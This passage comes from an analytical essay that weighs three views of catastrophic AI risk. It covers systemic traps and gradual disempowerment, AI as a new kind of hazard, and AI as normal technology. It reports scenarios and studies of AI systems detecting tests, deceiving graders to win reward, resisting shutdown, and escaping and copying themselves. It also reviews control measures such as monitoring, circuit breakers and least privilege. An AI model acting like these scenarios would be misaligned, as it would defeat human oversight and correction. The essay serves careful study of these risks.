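| Chemical pollution | Long-lasting compounds harm people and ecosystems | 4 | Mixed |
| Existential technology | Arms races produce weapons of mass destruction | 4 | Mixed |
| Technological autonomy | Automated systems that people rely on stop serving human needs | 2–3 | Growing |
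| Dis- and misinformation | Digital media spread falsehoods and destabilise democracies | 3–4 | Growing |

The team judged that 12 of the 14 traps could be in the advanced, trapping phase, although four may have reached only phase 3. Technological autonomy, which the team assessed by looking at AI and robotics, was one of the two less advanced traps. But it was growing, and it worsened eight other traps, with no trap on the list worsening more. The rating is three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

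The authors also considered how each trap affects each of the other 13, which makes 182 pairings. One trap reinforced the other in 45 per cent of them and dampened it in only 3 per cent. The rest were neutral or uncertain.

These percentages summarise the opinions of a small group of authors, nearly all affiliated with the same centre, who proposed the traps, chose the indicators and did the scoring themselves. The selection rules also favoured a gloomy result, because they admitted only traps with a mechanism that makes escape harder. A count of links does not show how strong any link is. The authors offer the exercise as a first step that others should scrutinise. It can suggest connections that specialists in one field would miss, but it cannot establish that the world is trapped or how likely a collapse is.

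### AI as a further step in dependence

People who hold the system view think AI matters mainly because of its effect on a network that is already fragile. They think it makes existing hazards more likely or worse without being their origin, and that it is another technology people may come to depend on. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on AI's effects on planetary systems, notes that when many organisations rely on the same models and data, a local failure can spread to all of them. CrowdStrike's file spread through the same kind of shared dependence.

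Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, suggests that AI could lead to catastrophe through smaller harms that weaken society over many years, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Most writers on existential risk from AI have instead imagined a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

In her example, set in 2040, no AI system could have ended civilization by itself. Convincing fakes have made it hard to know what is true, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and cheap connected devices have given criminals a way into homes and power networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Governments cannot organise a joint response because their citizens no longer trust them or one another, and regional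 conflicts grow into wars.

The story is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. She considers the objection that people have recovered from the collapse of past civilizations, and replies that today's world is far more connected. Her example is COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, because food, power and government kept going almost everywhere even though it killed millions of people and disrupted trade for years.

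People could also lose control of the technosphere without any crash. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This need gives ordinary people bargaining power beyond voting and shopping. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, each employer and ministry has a good reason to use it, and people's bargaining power shrinks even if nobody intends this. Losses in one area can cause losses in others, because those who gain economic power can use it to influence politics and culture.

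Haff's rules raise a similar worry. He thinks the technosphere must provide for most people because it depends on their work. If machines did that work, the technosphere would no longer have to provide for most people.

*Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, compares this future to oil states, whose governments are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison is helpful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on public jobs and services while allowing little political opposition, so a population can evidently live comfortably and still have very little influence.

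For the same reason, prosperity would not prove that people were still in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A company that lets software plan its deliveries has not reached that point if its managers can still change the software's goals or switch it off. The company would be closer to that point if nobody remembered how to plan deliveries and every competitor used the same software.

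Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team on much the same grounds as Donges and colleagues criticised Haff. Both scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening and organise against it, so there would be more conflict and more reversals than in either scenario. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through.

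This is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness. However, some forms of resistance depend on the leverage that people would be losing. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people object while their work still matters. They may have some time to do so. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone.

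Pérez-Ortiz is concerned with the combined effects of many AI systems that each work as intended, whereas AI safety research is mostly about whether a system pursues the goals its makers gave it and stays under control. Pérez-Ortiz gives self-driving cars as an example. They drive more efficiently, which lowers emissions in use by about 21 per cent on average. They also make travel easier, so people travel more, and estimates of the increase per household range from 2 to 47 per cent. Once manufacturing and infrastructure are included, autonomous electric cars may emit about 8 per cent more than electric cars with drivers.

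Pérez-Ortiz generalizes from cases like this to areas such as climate policy, where the goals are in dispute and every intervention has side effects. She hypothesizes that in these areas, AI built for efficiency or some other narrow aim is more likely to destabilize the wider system than to stabilize it. The paper rightly presents this as a claim that evidence could refute. But researchers have no agreed measure of a whole system's stability, and extra emissions from cars are a far smaller harm than the collapse of civilization. As a remedy, she proposes "planet-centred AI", in which developers would consider effects on the wider system from the start.

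### Which technologies to control

A theory that covers every technology may be little help in deciding which ones to control. Nuclear weapons and payroll software both belong to the technosphere, and no government can treat them alike. This objection is most damaging to Haff, who advises people to abandon the idea of controlling the technosphere and accept that its energy use will grow, while trying to direct the growth towards fields such as medicine and removing carbon from the air. A regulator could not use this advice to decide what to do about AI or synthetic biology.

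Perrow, by contrast, did rank technologies, weighing how catastrophic an accident could be against the benefits and the cost of alternatives. He concluded that societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict genetic engineering and some kinds of shipping, and tolerate but improve airlines, mines and chemical plants. His ranking was specific enough for others to dispute, and his verdict on nuclear power looks doubtful today, since coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution.

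The system view's most useful advice concerns the connections between technologies. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that suppliers should release updates in stages, that hospitals and airlines should not all rely on one supplier, and that staff should know how to work without computers for a few days. Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to map the system that an AI product will enter, compare the product with a non-AI solution, and agree in advance on what would make them withdraw it. These demands would rise with the potential for irreversible harm, so a program that turns the turbines on a wind farm would need only the usual tests.

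The advice on the slower dangers is less developed. Kasirzadeh proposes separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. She does not say how much accumulated damage should prompt them to act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to go into managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can meet their basic needs, which is closer to welfare policy than to controlling a technology. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

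The system view also fits some hazards poorly. An engineered virus could kill people even in a society with sturdy power grids and well-tested software, although air travel would help it spread. Nuclear weapons can destroy a city whether or not its computers are working. An AI system that pursued its own goals and could resist correction might be another danger of this kind. Even if governments repaired every weak link in the technosphere, they would still have to control these technologies directly.

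## The view that AI is a new kind of hazard

Some researchers think AI needs its own category because an advanced AI system could respond to people's attempts to stop it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this case in *Human Compatible* (2019), and the philosopher Toby Ord made it in *The Precipice* (2020). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, holds a cautious version of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present the most alarming version in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

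Paul Christiano set out this view in three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. The AI Safety Foundation's programme, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, lists them under alignment, oversight and coordination. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, and he sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

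*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "loss of control" for any situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

### The argument

These writers differ on details, and none of them sets out the case in exactly this form, but their reasons for a separate category come to the following:

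1. Developers can build AI systems that are more capable than people at most kinds of work, including planning and persuasion.
2. Companies and governments have strong reasons to build such systems as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions.
3. Nobody has a reliable way to give an agent exactly the goals its makers intend, or to check afterwards which goals it has.
4. An agent with unintended goals will often have reason to gain resources, avoid shutdown and mislead the people who might correct it.
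5. A capable enough agent could find ways around the measures meant to stop it, and many copies could do so at once in many fields.
6. The methods people use to manage older hazards work badly against something with all these abilities.
7. AI therefore needs its own category, with its own methods of testing and control.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position co-written by Yudkowsky and Soares, supports the first step by arguing that nothing halts AI progress at the human level. It cites the board game Go, in which programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. Go has fixed rules and a computer can play millions of practice games, so it is a better guide to how capable AI can become than to how quickly it will get there in business or war. Russell and Ord explain why passing the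 human level would matter. Humans decide what happens to gorillas because they are more intelligent, not stronger, and Russell thinks humanity could end up in the gorillas' position.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold before people lose control of an AI system. The system must be capable of undermining control and tend to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. They report that experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never be capable enough or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

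The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has published a similar argument, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith's version ends with AI systems disempowering humanity. The case for a separate category doesn't need so strong a conclusion, since a hazard can be new in kind even if people usually contain it. But the case does depend on the sixth step, about the methods for managing older hazards, and writers on AI risk have spent much less effort on that step than on how an AI system might go wrong.

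### Five properties

Unlike a river overtopping a flood wall, an AI agent can pursue an objective and change its methods when something gets in the way. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano describes how an AI system resisting a government might recruit human allies and play off people with conflicting goals. It might also leave the public unsure whether AI was causing the trouble or a government or company was abusing AI.

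Christiano added that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. That undermines testing, a basic tool of safety engineering, because a crash test, for example, is informative only if the car performs as it would on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, as American regulators revealed in 2015, but an AI system might come to recognise tests without anyone having planned it.

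Developers can also easily duplicate a trained AI model by copying its files, whereas every new surgeon needs more than a decade of training. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises a scenario of Christiano's in which a group of AI agents takes over the company that built it, escapes, and ends up as billions of copies in control of the internet's infrastructure. Each running copy needs its own share of computing hardware, however, so the number of copies would depend on how many chips the agents could access.

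The same AI model can write software, draft a contract and answer questions about viruses. Governments mostly divide hazards by field, with one agency for medicines and another for aircraft, and a general-purpose system doesn't fit that division. Such a system could also use its ability in one field to overcome an obstacle in another, for instance by earning money online to rent more computers.

AI can also help build its successors. In February 2026, OpenAI said one of its models had been "instrumental in creating itself", because staff had used it to debug its own training and diagnose its test results (Chatonsky, 2026, *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*). Paul Christiano's main short-term worry is that "the process of AI development itself is increasingly automated" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). As AI does more of the research,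 better AI may arrive faster, leaving people less time to check each version. In the podcast interview, Christiano gave a chance of about one in three that developers who did not slow down would have superintelligence within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Finally, AI developers do not fully understand what they make. Engineers design a bridge part by part and can say what each part is for, whereas developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. So far, they can only partly explain how the network produces those outputs. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviours a model will show.

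### Why different goals can lead to the same subgoals

Russell's best-known example is a robot that someone sends to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to prevent that. Money, computing power and information are also useful for almost any goal. A system also has a reason to keep its current goal. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips will make fewer of them if its owner gives it a different goal. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed this idea, and researchers call such aims convergent instrumental goals, or convergent subgoals.

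The original goal can be harmless. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern neural networks, in which an AI system is asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the air. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a more intelligent one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton isn't much reassured by this, because today's systems mainly try to achieve "whatever goal you give them", and a very capable one might still take control away from people as the easiest way to get things done.

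In 2021 the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues published mathematical proofs along these lines. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and ranks them in random order. It will choose to be switched off only if it ranks that state first, which has a 1 in 10 chance. With *n* states the chance is 1/*n*, so the more states an agent could reach if it kept running, the smaller the share of goals that favour shutdown.

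Thorstad answers that this kind of counting would also support implausible conclusions. He imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are nine others, the same arithmetic gives a 92 per cent chance (100/109) that the agent prefers Dreamland. Designers could then make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want. Developers also don't choose goals at random.

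Thorstad objects more broadly that an agent can find something useful without being willing to pursue it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would care so little about people that they would disempower all of humanity to get what they want, and he thinks no one has shown this.

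Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position in between. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events, with goals drawn at random, and concludes that power is useful for most goals. But this often isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. If it must choose between more money and more information, for example, neither may give more power for every purpose, so its choice depends on its goals. The agent is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining total or nearly total power, since it could then achieve almost anything it wanted.

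Convergent subgoals are therefore a weak guide to how an AI office assistant will behave, but a better guide to how a system already close to overpowering its rivals will behave. Thorstad's criticism weakens the case for catastrophe more than the case for treating AI as a separate category of hazard. That second case requires only that some capable systems sometimes resist correction.

### How training can reward looking good

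Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. But a rating measures how good an answer looks to the person rating it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes Hinton's warning that a system that gives answers people like may not be pursuing the goals they intended. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no more likely to be correct.

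In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) imagines an AI called Alex, a skilled planner that understands how its makers train it. If its graders misjudge 5 tasks in every 100, Alex scores well on 95 by always being honest and on all 100 by giving the graders whatever they will approve of, so training favours the second strategy. Alex would behave well wherever people could check its work and deceive them only where they could not. Cotra expects that once human control weakened, Alex would probably try to take full control of its surroundings, especially its rewards.

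A system can also learn the wrong goal if its training is too narrow. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location rather than the coin, and its behaviour before the coin was moved could not have shown which goal it had learned.

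Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours in order to run more medical trials. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would make mistakes this crude. When he put the plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he called far from the best, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Language models seem to absorb enough human morality to avoid absurdly literal readings of instructions.

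This is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry, but much weaker evidence against Cotra's version, because a system that had learned to please its graders would give the same answer. Asking a model what it would do therefore cannot settle the matter. Researchers need to watch how systems behave when they appear to believe that nobody is checking, or find out how the systems work internally.

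### Comparison with older hazards

Each of the five properties has a precedent among older hazards or technologies:

| Property of AI | Nearest precedent | How the precedent differs |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues objectives and adapts to countermeasures | Hostile states, reckless corporations | They act through people, who can refuse, leak or defect |
| Can be copied at once | Pathogens, computer worms | Pathogens evolve but do not plan, and worms follow a fixed program |
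| Works across every domain | Electricity | It powers almost any machine but does not select a use |
| Helps to build its successors | Evolving bacteria, machine tools | Mutations are random, and tools need engineers to direct them |
| Makers do not fully understand it | General anaesthetics, which doctors used long before anyone could explain them | A drug acts on one patient at a time and cannot recognise a trial |

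Earlier technologies could also do harm quickly. A missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour, and in January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. But a missile destroys itself along with its target, and Slammer could do little except copy itself.

A large corporation comes closest to having all of these features. It pursues profit, finds ways around regulations, operates in many fields and founds new companies, and it may be too complicated for anyone inside to understand fully. But its employees need sleep and wages, they can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and a court can send them to prison. A corporation also cannot double its expert staff overnight. AI systems might escape these limits, although for now they need people to run the power stations and chip factories they depend on. The case for treating AI as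 a new kind of hazard therefore rests on the combination of features, especially goal-seeking together with rapid copying and a reduced need for human cooperation.

A combination of familiar elements is a new kind of hazard when the methods that work against each element fail against the whole. A cheap drone with a grenade attached combines an aircraft, a camera and a bomb, and armies have mostly responded by adapting defences they already had. Nuclear weapons combine blast, fire and radiation, which were also familiar, but ordinary defences offered so little protection that governments gave these weapons their own treaties and inspectors.

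Quarantine works against a virus partly because a virus cannot persuade people to let it out. Deterrence works against a state because its leaders could lose cities in retaliation. Releasing software in stages, as CrowdStrike now does, works if a program behaves the same way on the first thousand machines as on the next million. A system that could multiply like a virus, bargain like a state and recognise a trial run would weaken all three methods. On this test, AI systems with all five properties in a strong form would be a new kind of hazard.

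The test is less conclusive for weaker systems. If operators can always cut the power to a data centre in time, the old methods still work, and AI resembles other dangerous machinery. Christiano doubts they always can. He told his audience that "our brakes" may already be too weak, and that developers should slow down now until they have the means to slow down later.

### Whether AI systems have goals

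Critics object that people attribute goals to AI systems that are only tools, much as they say a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer without meaning it literally. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about scheming computers, so a model may write like a schemer without having any goal.

Defenders reply that their argument is about what AI systems do and doesn't require them to be conscious or malicious. A chess program feels no wish to win, but if a player blocks one attack it will soon find another, and the best way to predict its next move is to assume that it is trying to win. Bengio and colleagues define deception and the other worrying capabilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects. The House of Lords Library quotes Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, who said in October 2025 that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would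 be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. Chatonsky compares the danger to building a house on an ant nest, which people do without hostility towards ants.

The reply answers the objection about minds but does not show how consistent the behaviour is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as self-preservation and strategic deception. It rates loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious flaws, not that the probability is low. One flaw is that nobody can be sure whether models that deceived people in tests were pursuing a goal or matching a pattern suggested by an artificial prompt.

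A model that imitates a villain in one test could do real damage during that test, but it might drop the role as soon as the task changed. A takeover would require systems that kept to their aims for weeks, across many tasks and against opposition. Uuk and colleagues looked only at models available up to mid-2025, so they did not cover later incidents such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also point out that researchers may never be able to responsibly gather realistic evidence of the most dangerous behaviour, since the obvious experiment would be to give a system the chance to escape. In their view, the evidence neither confirms nor refutes the theoretical argument.

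### Whether AI is the largest risk

People who think AI is a distinct hazard often also think it is the largest one. In his first Toronto lecture, Christiano said that for most people in the room "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Ord ranks AI above every other existential risk of the coming century. These claims about the size of the risk do not follow from the claim that AI is a new kind of hazard.

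A hazard can be new in kind without being large. Space debris has no close precedent, because fragments of old satellites can smash other satellites and create more fragments, but it has killed nobody. A technology can also be a very large source of risk without needing a new category. If AI mainly made pandemics and cyberattacks more likely, it might add more danger than anything else, but the right response would still be better defences against both. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that making human extinction from AI less likely should be "a global priority", as it is for dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could agree with that statement and still think AI belongs in an existing category.

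Proponents of the claim that AI is the largest risk need to give probabilities and compare AI with other dangers, and the numbered argument does neither. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to Chatonsky, Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. These are different events, since people might survive a takeover, but the gap is still wide given that both men accept much the same argument. Much of it must come from other judgements, such as how soon superintelligence will arrive and whether governments will act.

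Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies, calls climate change the stronger known risk and AI a more uncertain one that could be worse. He wants governments to treat climate change as urgent and take precautions against AI. If officials agreed only that AI is a distinct kind of hazard, they would have reason to fund new kinds of testing and reliable ways to shut systems down, which might cost little compared with what the world spends on climate. They would also need evidence that the risk from AI is larger before moving money away from climate policy or pandemic defences.

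## The view that AI is a powerful but normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think societies can manage AI with much the same methods they used for electricity and the internet. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Columbia University's Knight Institute published in April 2025. Although they call AI "normal", they expect it to change working life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades and with people still in charge.

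"AI as Normal Technology" uses the word "normal" in three ways. As a description, it means that today's AI is a tool rather than something like a separate species. As a prediction, it means that AI will remain a tool for as far ahead as anyone can usefully foresee, a claim that a reader can doubt while accepting the description. As a prescription, it means that people should keep control of AI, which, according to the paper, they can do without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

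Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They also leave out military AI because much of it is secret and they think it needs separate analysis, but this is a large omission for anyone interested in civilizational risk.

### From invention to everyday use

They expect gradual change mainly because a technology passes through several stages, each at its own pace. Inventors find a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using the products, and organisations and laws eventually adapt. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and people who make simple apps for themselves are early adopters. His example of adaptation is "extreme personalization", presumably software tailored to each user.

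The last stage was the slow one for electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for factory productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised their workers.

The need for safety slows AI further where mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting what doctors had already worked out. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trials, whereas the program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

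Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, not when a company trains it, so even a sudden advance in a laboratory would leave time to notice problems and respond. This argument is convincing for hospitals and factories, but weaker for dangers that can arise before organisations adopt the technology, such as a criminal using a new model or an AI system escaping from its developer.

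### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to change one's surroundings). People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and think it makes little sense to ask whether AI is more intelligent than people when people can use AI themselves.

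On this account, people would lose control of AI in two steps. AI systems would first gain power as they became more capable, and would then use it against people's interests. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make a system pursue what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to stop that growth from giving AI systems power.

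They list many ways to do it. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, monitoring can alert people when it behaves oddly, and a circuit breaker can halt it when it crosses a set limit. Under the computer security rule of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person would either slow everything down or approve decisions without checking them. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work, as supervising machines did in factories.

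All of this assumes that people can withhold power from a capable system, but the system might persuade them to hand it over, as a prisoner might talk a guard into giving him the keys. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that subjects in existing tests of AI persuasion give up little, for example by donating a £20 bonus to charity. So the evidence for dangerous persuasion is thin, but that is no reason to think that AI's ability to persuade will stop at the human level.

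### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor would make the companies that build and use AI mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little reason to take care. After the 2010 "flash crash", for example, in which automated trading may have played a part, new rules halted trading when prices moved too sharply. They concede that a single company could become so large that its failure would cause civilization to collapse. An AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device, for instance, might destroy data everywhere. They therefore want many suppliers rather than a few.

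"AI as Normal Technology" defines an arms race as a contest in which competitors deploy AI without enough oversight because careful ones would lose. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed this way, until regulators made them bear the costs of poor safety. Among makers of self-driving cars, the more careful companies have done better. Waymo, which has a strong safety culture, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Social media companies have faced less pressure to be careful because it is hard to prove that a company's algorithm caused a particular harm, and the paper predicts the same problem for some uses of AI.

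They do not expect a similar race between countries, because a country that deploys unsafe AI will mostly harm itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never set off a race like the one in nuclear weapons. But they leave out a race in military AI, the equivalent of the nuclear weapons race that endangered civilization.

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password, as an example of misuse. An AI model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a criminal from an advertiser, so if its makers train it to refuse, they will either block honest users or let criminals through. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which already work against human attackers. Against biological weapons, they would screen purchases of dangerous materials. However, an email filter that misses one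 message in a hundred is still useful, while missing a single order for a deadly virus could be a disaster.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions on a vast scale, the most speculative of the AI risks it discusses. A risk is speculative in this sense if further research might show that it is zero. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question, whereas no measurement could settle the chance of nuclear war.

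"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot that is told to get paperclips as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. The paper treats deliberate deception by AI as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI systems to detect deception. The robot example does not cover a system like Cotra's imagined Alex, which would pass every early test. Protection against such a system would depend on how good the methods for detecting deception become.

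### Resilience or restriction

Governments have to choose policies before they know who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means improving society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation policies include requiring licences to build such AI and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table follows an invented case in which a company trains a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software.

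| | Resilience: the model is widely available and governments pay for better defences | Drastic restriction: only a few licensed companies may hold such a model |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is normal** | Hospitals and power companies find and repair their own flaws. Criminals use the model too, and some attacks succeed before engineers finish the repairs. | Hospitals go without. Within months a thief or a foreign laboratory has a similar model, and the flaws are still there. The licensed companies dominate the market. |
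| **AI is not normal** | The model has aims of its own. Copies are running everywhere, nobody can recall them, and those the defenders use may not be on the defenders' side. | Inspectors have few sites to watch and may be able to shut the model down. If it leaks, or others learn to build one cheaply, the protection ends. |

If this view is right, restricting AI does harm because it takes tools away from defenders, concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone relying on one barrier. If it is wrong, the resilience approach could do even more harm. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that spreading open models might release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

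One way to choose is to compare expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that AI is not normal, *L* the loss that restriction would prevent in that case, and *C* the cost of restriction if AI is normal. Restriction is the better bet when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If *L* is a thousand times *C*, this holds whenever *p* is above roughly 1 in 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can compute the odds, but nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and people's guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They also doubt that restriction would reduce the danger at all, and they object to governments limiting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their doubt about whether restriction works matters most, because with stakes this unequal, even a very rough *p* could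 justify restriction unless restriction fails to prevent the loss.

The choice is less stark than the table suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. Three contain measures that would help whatever AI becomes, such as protecting a free press, hiring technical experts in government, and setting up early warning systems. Only the fourth group, which includes releasing open models and having several competing regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the measures in that group cautiously and being ready to change course.

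### The 2026 restatement

The thesis has persuaded more people about jobs than about safety. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that average economic growth and low unemployment fit the idea of AI as a normal technology, but asked what would happen if the idea was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They read Thompson as saying that AI's unforeseeable dangers justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling certain products.

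They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be.

They kept their preference for resilience and their main objection to restriction. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to control more and more of what people build and publish. They cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer under an arms export law. Courts and officials eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking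 and shopping.

Their position on attackers changed more. In 2025 they had said that advances in finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. They now warned that AI might weaken that advantage and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also stressed that slow adoption protects jobs but not computer networks, since an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before doing harm.

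They were also more willing to accept limited restrictions. The first essay listed export controls on hardware among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject. The 2026 Knight Institute essay calls chip controls a modest intervention, though of little use for keeping dangerous abilities scarce. It also allows that testing models before release, or briefly limiting access to them, could give defenders time to prepare.

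The 2026 essay also explains why governments have neglected resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is bad at, whereas a president can impose a restriction alone. This explanation is honest, but it weakens the case for choosing resilience over restriction. If Congress never funds the defences, the alternative to restriction is having neither restrictions nor defences. The essay is also about misuse, so it does not strengthen the earlier answer on misalignment.

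In a lecture that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle. He took that possibility seriously but said he was not losing sleep over it, because no single laboratory achievement would put everyone out of work. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), he still described AI as comparable to earlier revolutionary technologies.

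### The AI Futures Project's reply

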